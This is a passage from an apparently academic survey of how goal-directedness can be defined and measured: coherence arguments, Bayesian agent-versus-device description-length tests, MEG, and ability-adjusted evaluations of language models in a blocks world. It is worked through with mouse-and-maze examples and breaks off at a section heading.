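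Shah objects to the last step because, if every policy maximises some utility function, learning that a system maximises one doesn't help us predict what it will do. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern probabilities, so they don't apply in a world without chance. Only transitivity remains, and ranking the history that actually occurred above all others satisfies it. Even the collector is coherent if she likes an afternoon of swapping stamps best. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* reaches the same conclusion about any observed history.

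Shah's objection applies only to the inference from intelligence alone to goal-directedness, and leaves open whether people will build goal-directed systems for other reasons. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence may still push systems towards pursuing goals, even if it doesn't logically require them to. *There are no coherence theorems* rejects an earlier step in the argument, denying that any theorem links failing to maximise expected utility to choosing a strategy that is worse than another available one.

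### Goals that behaviour can contradict

All these constructions rely on utility functions that can reward anything, including the system's own actions at every step. Behaviour can contradict more restricted utility functions. For example, *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers only utility functions that depend on the state of the world at some final time, and assumes a world without chance.

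Suppose a mouse can move between any two of three rooms at each step, but always stays in the room where it starts. If its goal is only about where it ends up, the first room must be at least as good as the other two, since the mouse stays there when it could leave. The same is true of the second and third rooms, so such a goal can explain the mouse's behaviour only if all three rooms have equal value. If the mouse always went to the first room instead, a higher value for that room would explain it.

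The theorem generalises this. A policy reveals an inconsistent preference if it sometimes passes up one final state for another and sometimes does the reverse, though it could have reached either. The two states must then have equal values. If chains of such equalities connect all the final states, the only value function that fits is one that assigns them all the same value. This is the serious answer to the charge that utility maximisation is an empty idea. The essay holds that coherence was always meant to concern utility over a specific kind of thing, typically outcomes that come long after the choices that lead to them.

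The restriction gives goals some content, but not enough to pick out agents. The marble in a bowl of syrup still meets it. If the observer assumes that the marble could have moved a little either way at each moment, its path fits a preference for ending up near the bottom. If the observer assumes that it had no alternative, its path fits any values, as with the stone that replaced the mouse in Rajcic and Søgaard's example. The restriction also excludes some agents, such as a dancer who achieves her goal but finishes where she began, because her goal concerned the steps and not her final position. The proof fails when the system can't observe the full state of the world, as animals usually can't.

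Restricting the outcomes is still one of the main fixes, and it lets an observer test how well a goal from the permitted set predicts behaviour. Another is to penalise each interpretation for its complexity. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* suggests this in reply to Shah. For a robot that only twitches, a program that works through a utility function is longer than one that simply produces the twitches, and it predicts no better. The penalty may be small, though. A utility function that copies a chess program doesn't need to list every position, because it can run the program and reward the matching move.

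An observer can also fix the goal in advance, change what the system's actions lead to, and check whether the system adapts as that goal requires. Or the observer can look inside the system. If one circuit in the mouse's brain rates outcomes and another uses those ratings to choose a move, an anatomist could find the division between reward and planner.

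## Comparing the description lengths of an agent and a device

Any behaviour can be explained by some goal, but the goal may take more or less space to state than the behaviour itself. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues used this difference to test whether a system is better described as a device, with an input-output rule, or as an agent, with a goal and a planner that pursues it. They calculate which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable. The test formalises Dennett's idea and, unlike most models that infer goals from actions, can show that a system is better described without a goal.

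### Two mixtures

The test needs a clearly identified system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. The observer doesn't know in advance which device or agent to consider, so each side of the comparison is a mixture, an average over many hypotheses weighted by their prior probabilities.

In the experiments, the system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right in a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device picks its next move using only its last move and what is in the cell ahead, which can be a wall, empty floor or one of the balloons. This makes 4 × 6 = 24 possible situations. One device might keep going straight until it faces a wall and then turn. Devices can also be random, with any probabilities for the four moves in each situation, and the mixture treats all such sets of probabilities as equally likely beforehand. If the system has been in a situation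 n times and made the four moves a, b, c and d times, the device mixture gives those moves the probability

3! × a! × b! × c! × d! / (n + 3)!

and the probability of the whole record is the product of these figures over all the situations.

An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. For each balloon, the observer works out the best moves from every cell. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and a different move with probability ε, where every value of ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Suppose that exactly one move is best at each step, and that the system made it on k of T steps. The goal then gives the record the probability

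1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × (1/3)^(T − k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T, and the 1/3 is there because three moves are wrong at each step. The agent mixture averages this over the four balloons.

Agents and devices start with equal probability. If the two mixtures give the record probabilities A and D, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues call this a subjective probability, since it depends on the observer's background knowledge and on the hypotheses in the mixtures.

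### From probabilities to bits

If a hypothesis gives a record the probability p, someone who already has the hypothesis needs about −log₂ p bits to write the record down. Stating the hypothesis also takes bits. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) summarises the principle of minimum description length, which is to prefer the explanation with the smallest total. Prior probabilities have the same effect as the bits needed to state the hypothesis, because a prior of 1/1,024 counts against a hypothesis exactly as much as 10 extra bits. The explanation with the smaller total is therefore the more probable one, and each bit saved doubles the odds in its favour.

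A utility function that merely copies a policy fails this test because it doesn't shorten the description. Suppose a mouse makes 30 moves through a maze of 200 squares to reach some cheese. Listing the moves takes 60 bits, at 2 bits for each choice among four directions. Naming the square with the cheese takes about 8 bits, and if there is only one best move at each step and the mouse always makes it, a planner can work out the moves from the goal. Describing the goal instead of the moves therefore saves about 52 bits. A utility function that rewards exactly the moves the mouse made fits the behaviour perfectly, but it must list those moves, so it takes 60 bits plus a few more for the instruction to reward them.

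### Six journeys through a maze

Orseau and colleagues moved the triangle along six kinds of path. The two middle columns below give the negative log likelihood, −ln p, of each path under the two mixtures. Lower numbers mean a better description, and one unit is about 1.44 bits.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 28 bits |
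| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 10 bits |
| Reaching a balloon by an inefficient route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 17 bits |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 37 bits |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by 49 bits |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 4 bits |

Most of these verdicts match intuition. Someone watching the triangle follow the walls might say that it wants to avoid them, but "turn right when there is a wall in front" covers everything it does. (The posterior that the paper prints for this path implies a gap of 17.24 units, not the 25.46 between the two likelihoods, but both strongly favour the device.)

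The inefficient route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it is stronger evidence of agency than the direct route. The odds in favour of an agent are about 98,000 to 1 for the inefficient route and 940 to 1 for the direct one. A longer record can contain more evidence, even if the system performs worse. The posterior therefore measures how sure the observer should be that the agent description is better, but it is a poor measure of how goal-directed the system is.

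The path with two destinations needed an extra assumption. If the agent can have only one goal, its description is 92.14 units long, much longer than the device's. Orseau and colleagues therefore added a switching prior, under which the agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The agent mixture still can't explain every path as a series of arbitrary goal changes, because a switch at step 50 adds about 5.3 units, while guessing a move at random adds 1.39. A new goal therefore has to predict about four moves correctly before it shortens the description.

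Neither mixture describes the random path well. Assigning probability 1/4 to each of the 100 moves would give a description length of only 138.63 units, shorter than either mixture's. But Bayes' rule divides all the probability between the two, and it gives the device 92%.

Adding one goal can reverse that result. Suppose the agent mixture also includes an agent that values all outcomes equally and so picks its moves at random. With five equally likely goals, the description length under this agent is 138.63 + ln 5 = 140.24 units, and the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour of an agent. The original result therefore depended on leaving indifference off the list of goals.

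### A rolling ball that counts as an agent

Orseau and colleagues did not include a system that simply moves in a straight line, but the result can be calculated from their formulas, and the calculations here are not from their paper. Suppose such a system moves in one direction for T steps towards one of the four balloons. Each step is the only best move towards that balloon. The cell ahead always looks empty, so the device mixture treats every step as the same situation.

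The agent mixture gives the record a probability of at least

A = 1/4 × 1/(T + 1)

because one goal in four fits, and the system made the best move every time. The device mixture gives

D = 3! × T! / (T + 3)! = 6 / ((T + 1)(T + 2)(T + 3))

The odds in favour of an agent are therefore about

A/D = (T + 2)(T + 3)/24

The odds in favour of the agent are slightly below even after 2 steps, 21 to 1 after 20 and 438 to 1 after 100. If the last step takes the system onto the balloon, facing a balloon counts as a new situation for the device mixture, and the odds after 20 steps rise to 73 to 1. A ball rolling across a flat floor would leave the same record.

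The fault lies in the choice of devices. An agent has only one unknown parameter, its degree of reliability, while a device has an unknown probability for each of the four moves. The device mixture includes the rule "keep going straight", but only as one point in a continuous range of random rules, so the absence of the other three moves has to be inferred from the record. Anyone who knew some mechanics would have included a separate hypothesis for the rolling ball.

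Suppose an observer gives a tenth of the device mixture's weight to a ball that picks a direction at random and keeps to it. After 20 steps, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of a device. It seems only fair to also give a tenth of the agent mixture's weight to an agent that never makes a mistake. The odds are then 1.4 to 1 in favour of an agent, and they approach even as the line gets longer. This seems right, since the observer cannot tell from a straight line to a balloon whether the thing was heading there or just rolling. The figure of 21 to 1 came from comparing agents with a poor set of devices.

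McGregor and colleagues similarly observe that the method in general assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start, and they doubt that it can distinguish the two even in principle. In their framework, a mechanism and a goal are two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not rival hypotheses about it. Orseau and colleagues also accept that every physical system can be described either way. It is therefore safer to read the posterior as a comparison of two descriptions than as the probability of a fact about the system.

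### The planner among the devices

Including every possible device avoids a poor choice of devices, but it limits how much shorter the agent description can be. Orseau and colleagues consider doing this with the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computer program and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. One of those programs is an interpreter, a general planner that takes in any goal and works out the best moves. Combining the interpreter with the agent's goal gives a device that behaves exactly like the agent. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the agent description can be at most about 500 bits shorter than the best device description, however long the record is.

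That limit depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for planning, the interpreter might take 5 bits, and the odds in favour of an agent could never go much above 32 to 1. The choice of language normally matters less as data accumulate, because the better hypothesis keeps predicting better, but here it always matters because the agent and the device that imitates it make identical predictions. The device's lead is also limited, because a utility function can contain the device's whole program and reward whatever that program would do. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same kind of translation to show that a copied goal with a trivial planner is among the simplest combinations of goal and planner that fit the behaviour.

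Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the Solomonoff prior with the speed prior, which also penalises a program for the time it takes to run. A device that contains a planner is then penalised for the time it spends planning. Agents aren't, because the test works out their best moves as part of the definition of an agent. But a slow device may now get a smaller penalty when it is described as an agent with a copied goal, so everything could look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of each goal twice, so that a goal of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^−2ℓ. In the maze of 200 squares, the cheese goal would then count as 16 bits and the copied goal as more than 120.

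There is no obvious reason to double the length instead of multiplying it by 1.5 or 3. Doubling also penalises real goals that are complicated. If a person's tastes take 10,000 bits to state, doubling adds another 10,000 bits to the agent description, even if those tastes explain the behaviour perfectly. The experiments don't test this remedy, because they use neither prior and consider only four goals, all equally likely.

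### Small choices and lucky rocks

The test is also weak when a system has few options. Suppose the mouse can go only left or right, and it goes to the cheese in all ten trials, with the cheese on each side five times. A device here reacts to the side the cheese is on, and an agent wants either to reach the cheese or to avoid it. The same formulas, adjusted for two moves, give the record a probability of 1/11 under the agent mixture and 1/36 under the device mixture, so the odds in favour of an agent are only 3.3 to 1. The test does better with a mouse that always turns left, which it classes as a device at odds of 77 to 1.

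The calculation does not determine what the first mouse wants, however. The test treats an ε of 1 as being as likely as an ε of 0, so a mouse that wants to avoid the cheese and always fails is as probable as one that wants it and always succeeds. Only an added assumption can distinguish the two, such as requiring ε to be below 1/2, as with β in Baker and colleagues' model. The problem is less severe in the maze with four directions, because knowing that a move is wrong still leaves three possibilities for the right one.

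The rock that blocks a pipe also takes the best action at every step, by accident. If the observer allows it only one action, staying where it is, both mixtures predict its behaviour with certainty and the probability that it is an agent stays at 50% permanently. If the observer allows it four actions and stopping the water is one of four candidate goals, the formula for the rolling ball applies, and the odds that the rock is an agent reach 21 to 1 after 20 steps. Further observation makes this error worse. The causal criterion handles the rock because it is based on what would happen if blocking the pipe had different consequences.

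### Mice with false beliefs

The agents in Orseau and colleagues' experiments make mistakes only at random, but real agents also make systematic mistakes. For example, an average chess player who wants to beat a grandmaster loses by consistently missing the same kinds of threat, not by playing well apart from an occasional random move.

Suppose a mouse walks ten squares down a corridor to where the cheese was yesterday, finds only a wall, and walks ten squares back towards where the cheese is today. If none of the observer's other candidate goals lies down the corridor, the first ten moves count as mistakes. The agent description is then 27.5 units long, barely shorter than the 27.7 for random guessing. The device description needs only the rule "go straight, and turn round at a wall", and takes 12.4 units. The odds in favour of a device are over three million to one, although most people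 would say the mouse was looking for cheese throughout.

The general theory can model this mouse better, because it allows an agent to be uncertain about its surroundings and to learn about them. An observer could add the hypothesis that the mouse believed the cheese was still there. But McGregor and colleagues proved that if the observer can attribute any belief at all, every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some set of beliefs. False beliefs therefore need a complexity penalty, just as goals do.

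The test can also miss an agent whose goal is not on the list. Kagan and colleagues describe artificial agents driven to take as many different paths through actions and states as they can. These agents perform as well as reward-maximising agents but vary their behaviour much more. In the maze, much of that variety would look like bad attempts to reach a balloon.

### A Go player that does no search

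Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo's policy network to show that a purely reactive system may still be much simpler to describe as an agent than as a device. A direct description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. They contrast it with the thermostat, which is a borderline case because the device description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

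Whether the network should count as an agent depends on whether agency requires planning, which a test of behaviour cannot settle. A giant lookup table that copied the network would get the same verdict. Even by the test's own standard, the verdict may not last. Suppose, for illustration, that the network's weights take 16 million bits, that it has 256 legal moves in each position, and that it plays the best move half the time. Without a model, each move takes 8 bits to record. Knowing the goal reduces this to an average of about 5 bits, with 1 bit to record whether the network played the best move and 8 more when it didn't. Knowing the weights reduces it to zero if the network always plays its top choice.

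The goal gives the shorter description for about the first 3.2 million moves, and the weights give the shorter one after that. The test would therefore reclassify the network from an agent to a device only because the observer had recorded more moves. The same would happen to any deterministic system that pursues its goal imperfectly, provided that the device class includes an exact description of its mechanism and the agent class treats its errors as random. The test also assumes that the observer can work out the best move, but nobody can do this for most Go positions.

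### Related proposals

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, used Bayes' rule on goals without dividing the world into agents and devices or picking out a system first. He wanted a definition of preferences for an ethical theory on which the best world is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. His setting is a grid of cells like the Game of Life, in which any finite pattern of cells is a candidate. The probability that a pattern has a certain utility function is

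P(utility | pattern) = P(pattern | utility) × P(utility) / P(pattern)

P(pattern | utility) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximise that utility would pick this pattern. Simpler utility functions have higher prior probability.

This method deals well with outcomes that almost anything would bring about. Nearly everything increases entropy, for example, but nobody thinks nearly everything has that goal. Suppose there are a million possible patterns and 900,000 of them increase entropy equally well. A chooser who wanted more entropy would pick each of these with probability 1/900,000, hardly more than the 1/1,000,000 for a chooser who didn't care. If only ten patterns are good at getting cheese, each has a probability of 1/10 under the cheese goal, which is 100,000 times as high as under indifference. Even if the cheese goal takes 8 more bits to state, it is about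 390 times as probable as indifference.

Oesterheld expects patterns with no real preferences to end up with constant utility functions, which make no difference to any decision. But if only ten of a million possible rocks would block a certain pipe, one of those ten gets the same high score for wanting to block it. Oesterheld treats a thing's goal as equivalent to the purpose of someone who chose it, and a rock that happens to fit the pipe looks as if someone chose it. He also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. This is hard to check because nobody can compute the sums over all patterns and utility functions.

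*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's measure of agency in bits. For a given goal and set of beliefs, the measure subtracts their length from the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the system. The score is the largest difference that any goal and beliefs produce. A goal that just copies the policy scores about zero, because it is as long as the policy. The interpreter is a problem here too, because if a planner can compute the best policy, the planner and the goal together make a program that does as well as any agent. No score can then be much higher than the length of the planner. Policies that no program can match score infinitely high.

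Xu and Rivera's own measure counts reward functions instead of bits. It takes the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding the best policy for it, then divides that by the probability of drawing the same policy at random. A goal made to fit one policy has little influence on the result, because it is one of many possible reward functions.

For example, suppose a mouse lives in a row of three squares, stays put if it tries to walk off either end, and cares almost as much about later rewards as about present ones. Always going right is one of eight policies, and it is best whenever the right-hand square has the highest reward. This happens for a third of reward functions, so the policy's score is (1/3)/(1/8), or about 2.7. A mouse that stays at whichever end it is on, and goes right from the middle, scores 0, because one end is almost always better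 than the other and a mouse at the worse end should leave.

Counting all possible reward functions is hard in larger worlds, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate the ratio. In random ten-state worlds where the system could always choose to stay put, the most useful clue was how often it did so. Policies that stayed put less often looked more goal-directed. In worlds without this structure, the best policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which makes them hard to distinguish from random ones.

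The rolling ball also passes this test. On a slope down to the right, it always goes right, so it gets the highest possible score in the row of three squares. Xu and Rivera compare goal-directed policies with random ones, and the ball is neither. They acknowledge that random policies are only a rough substitute for Orseau and colleagues' mixture of devices.

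## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Orseau and colleagues' test compares a goal with mechanical explanations, so its result depends on which mechanisms the observer thought to include. MacDermott and colleagues leave mechanisms out and measure how much better a goal predicts a system's policy than random guessing would. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is meant to show how goal-directed a system is, which Orseau and colleagues' posterior does not show.

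### From a goal to a prediction

A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because agents differ in how well they pursue their goals. MEG therefore allows for every level of success:

1. Choose the decisions to examine and a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's real behaviour, and subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess.

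The most random policy is the one with the highest entropy, the average of −ln p over its choices, where p is the probability of the action chosen. For example, a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.6, if getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse could do this by going the correct way every time the cheese is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right, which has an entropy of 0.34. Going the correct way 80% of the time on both sides has an entropy of 0.50. MEG uses the second policy because this requires no assumptions about the mouse beyond how well it does.

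For a single decision among n actions, the score is

MEG = max over q of E[ln q(action) − ln(1/n)]

where q ranges over the policies from step 2 and E is the average over what the system really does. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The best predictor of the mouse that approaches the cheese with probability 0.8 is the policy that does the same, so

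MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

Over 1,000 trials this comes to 278 bits, exactly what the economical code saved in recording the same mouse's choices. But MEG includes only the savings that come from the goal, as the fifth mouse in this table shows.

| Mouse | MEG for the cheese, in nats |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes to it with probability 0.8 | 0.19 |
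| Goes to it with probability 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Flips a coin | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 |
| Goes away from it with probability 0.8 | 0.19 |

The mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but knowing about the cheese doesn't help to predict it.

For tasks with many moves, modelled as Markov decision processes, MacDermott and colleagues prove that the most random policies have much the same form as Baker and colleagues' model of goal inference. β again sets how reliable the system is, and the value of each action accounts for imperfect later choices too. To find the best β, a program raises it if the real system does better than the predicted one and lowers it if the real system does worse, until their expected utilities match.

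An observer who has only a record of behaviour can average over the record instead of the policy. This estimate is unbiased only if the predictor is chosen in advance, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased without that condition. MEG uses the predictor that best fits the record, which inflates the score for short records. Over ten trials, a coin-flipping mouse scores 0.05 on average, which is higher than the 0.02 scored by the mouse with the poor nose, which reached the cheese six times out of ten.

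### Scale, luck and influence

Doubling every utility, or adding 10 to each, leaves MEG unchanged. Neither change alters the maximum-entropy policies, but doubling the utilities halves the best β. MEG needs this property because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. If an observer fixed β at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese would score 0.57 with utilities of +1 and −1 but 0.67 with +2 and −2.

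Multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score either, so pursuing the cheese and avoiding it score the same. MEG measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be one as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. The last mouse in the table would then score −0.19.

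Scale invariance also separates a system's choices from its luck. In Kenton and colleagues' example, ice sometimes makes the mouse slip to the wrong side, which halves the mouse's expected utility but leaves its MEG at 0.19. Oddly, the score stays at 0.19 if the mouse slips 49% of the time but drops to 0 if it slips exactly half the time, because MEG depends on whether the mouse's choice makes a difference, not on how large that difference is.

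The score drops to 0 here because, in general, a system has no goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it chooses actions uniformly at random, so the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance. For the same reason, a constant utility function always scores 0. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) requires only that an agent respond optimally, so under its definition a constant utility function makes every variable an agent.

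The highest possible score is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each one. A system reaches it by following the single best policy or the single worst one. For 30 moves, each in one of four directions, the maximum is 30 × ln 4, or about 41.6, compared with 0.69 for one choice between left and right. A high score may therefore reflect a long task rather than a strongly goal-directed system, so comparisons are safest within one task.

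If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score over a set of candidate utility functions. For the cheese there are effectively three: preferring to have it, preferring not to, and not caring. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's actions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. An observer can therefore detect a goal without looking far ahead, but a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show whether that state is the system's final goal or a means to it.

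### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between the two corners. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards 30% of the time. It gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In the first experiment, the system followed the best policy but made a random move with a fixed probability. The "known goal" scores use the real rewards, and the "unknown goal" scores come from a neural network that searched for the utility function over squares that best predicted the behaviour.

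| Probability of a random move | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores correctly fall as behaviour becomes more random. The first column starts surprisingly low, given that a perfect policy for the one-square goal scored 37.8 in the second experiment. This is probably because MEG's predictor assigns serious mistakes a lower probability than minor ones, whereas this system was just as likely to make a random move at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' model of an agent, which has a constant error rate, would fit the system better. A low MEG can therefore result from a mismatch between the system's pattern of mistakes and the one built into the predictor.

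The second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured the optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal is larger, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for the goal. The score for the known goal drops by more than half, with a slight rise at the end, even though every policy was optimal for its task. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the real rewards do.

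In the first row, the unknown-goal score should be at least as high as the known-goal score, provided the network can represent the real rewards. It is lower because the search can miss the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the unknown-goal score as a lower bound.

### A rock with a perfect score

Comparing a goal only with chance lets in many non-agents. Suppose that the rock blocking a pipe could have had any of eight sizes, and that only its actual size stops the water. Treat the size as the decision, and assign a utility of 1 to a blocked pipe and 0 to an open one. The policy that is best for blocking the pipe predicts the rock's size with certainty, and a uniform guess gives it a probability of 1/8. The rock's score is

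ln 1 − ln(1/8) = ln 8 = 2.08

This is the maximum for eight options, and about eleven times the score of the mouse that goes to the cheese four times out of five. MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the score follows from their definition. The rock affects the water, so the zero-influence result doesn't exclude it. The score would be 0.69 if rocks came in only two sizes, and 0 if they came in only one.

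Part of the problem is that MEG's baseline is a uniform choice among the options, whatever physics would lead us to expect. A marble in a bowl of syrup gets the maximum score for reaching the bottom if the observer assumes that it could have moved either way at each moment. A thermostat that never makes a mistake also gets the maximum, as would a lookup table that copied the perfect mouse. An observer who has already decided that something is an agent can use MEG to measure how closely its behaviour follows a goal, but the score alone is weak evidence that it is an agent.

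The score also depends on which variables the goal concerns. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative. They instead measure goals that concern other variables, such as the squares in a grid. This only partly solves the problem, because a full record of the squares a mouse visits usually reveals every move it made. A utility function over whole paths could then fit its behaviour as easily as one over actions. The CliffWorld experiments avoided this by giving each square a fixed value.

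An observer can also miss a goal by leaving out the variable it concerns. A mouse that always goes to a lamp scores 0.69 for the lamp, but 0 for cheese placed independently of the lamp. If the cheese is always beside the lamp, both score 0.69, and moving the cheese would show which one the mouse was after. The scores cover only the situations the system meets, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if different first moves take them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might separate real goals from coincidental ones, but they leave this to later work.

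### Black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard object to behavioural measures, and to MEG in particular. Several of their examples concern systems that cannot affect the outcome. If there is no cheese in the maze, every strategy is equally good, so wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese. Their example of a stone that craves cheese raises the same problem.

The zero-influence result answers both, since the mouse and the stone score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in a maze without cheese, so every behaviour there is equally goal-directed. They are right, but this isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, because an observer can't learn how much a mouse wants cheese from choices that don't affect whether it gets any. However, the score does give a false negative when a mouse searches every corner of the empty maze for cheese, since the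 mouse still scores 0 for getting cheese. Scheffler's searchers for the Holy Grail likewise had no goal object to guide them.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in the hole whether it goes left or right. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether the zero-influence result covers this case, because an observer could model the two directions as leading to different states with the same utility. The result is stated only for causal diagrams with no path from the decision to the utility, but its proof needs only that all policies have the same expected utility. That is true here however one draws the diagram, so the mouse scores 0 for reaching the black hole. It could still score 0.69 for entering from the left if the observer counts that as a separate outcome.

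The zero-influence result doesn't help decide how narrowly to describe a goal. A mouse that always takes the only piece of cheese scores 0.69 for wanting that piece, for wanting any cheese and for wanting food. If one side has cheddar and the other has brie, a mouse that always takes the cheddar scores 0.69 for wanting cheddar and 0 for wanting cheese in general, because both sides have cheese. But no series of trials excludes every finer description, such as wanting cheddar only on weekdays. In CliffWorld, a system that wanted any of four squares scored higher for wanting only the nearest ones, which suggests that MEG also tends to favour narrow goals.

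The last objection concerns two mice that move at the same moment, each able to smell the cheese and see what the other decides. Each decision then depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculations fail. If the mice compete for the cheese, one that sees its rival walk away must also judge whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

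Letting each mouse see only the other's previous move removes the loop. If the second mouse also follows a fixed policy, the observer can treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings, and MEG works as before. The difficulty arises when the second mouse adapts, because calculating MEG requires knowing what expected utility the first mouse would have achieved with other policies, and this depends on how the second mouse would have responded to each of them. This problem is unrelated to zero influence and affects any measure that compares a system's policy with alternatives in a world containing other agents.

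### Being unable and not trying

The mouse with the poor nose scores 0.02 whether it can barely smell the cheese or smells it perfectly and hardly cares. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by measuring how far a system uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result)

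If separate tests show that the mouse can tell where the cheese is only 60% of the time, its 60% success rate is the best it could achieve, and its score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5) = 1. If it can always tell, its score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. For the stone, the formula gives 0/0, because the stone's actual, random and best possible results are all the same, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for ability in this way might deal with the stone.

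Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to language models, which acted by typing commands in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks. There were four tasks:

- Information Gathering: measure the blocks with an inaccurate ruler, as often as the model likes, then build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
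- Plan and Execute: work out the best division and build it.
- Combined Task: do all of this, starting with the measurements.

They also tested each step separately. To estimate how well a model could do the whole task, they simulated it 10,000 times using the model's results on the steps. For Cognitive Effort, each simulation drew the number of arrangements the model usually listed, picked that many at random, added the model's typical errors in judging heights, and chose the arrangement that looked best. Five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways, so none of the tasks was very hard.

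The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. No model made full use of its abilities on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them and built a poor tower.

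The scores depended on how fully a model used its abilities, not just on how skilled it was. No model was perfect on Plan and Execute, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was excellent at building towers on request but did no better than other models on the full task, so it scored lower. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks. The length of the conversation doesn't explain why models fell short of their abilities, at least for the Gemini models, which generally did better when the experimenters led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to manage the whole task.

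The estimate of ability is the weak point because it assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model also measured carelessly in the separate test, its estimated ability would fall and its score would rise, so a model that made equally little effort on every task could get a perfect 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, and the extra measurements that models took in the separate test support it. The study also excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. These runs came mostly from the smaller models, and excluding them may have raised those models' scores, since drifting off task is one way of failing to pursue a goal.

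A model with a low score may also still have goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and either aim conflicts with measuring a block ten times. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a way to model such trade-offs. It assumes that a model succeeds when a tendency such as risk aversion falls within a suitable range, so the model can fail by having too much of it or too little. The blocks tasks did not penalise extra measurements, so they could not show when a model was right to stop.

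### Tests from 2026

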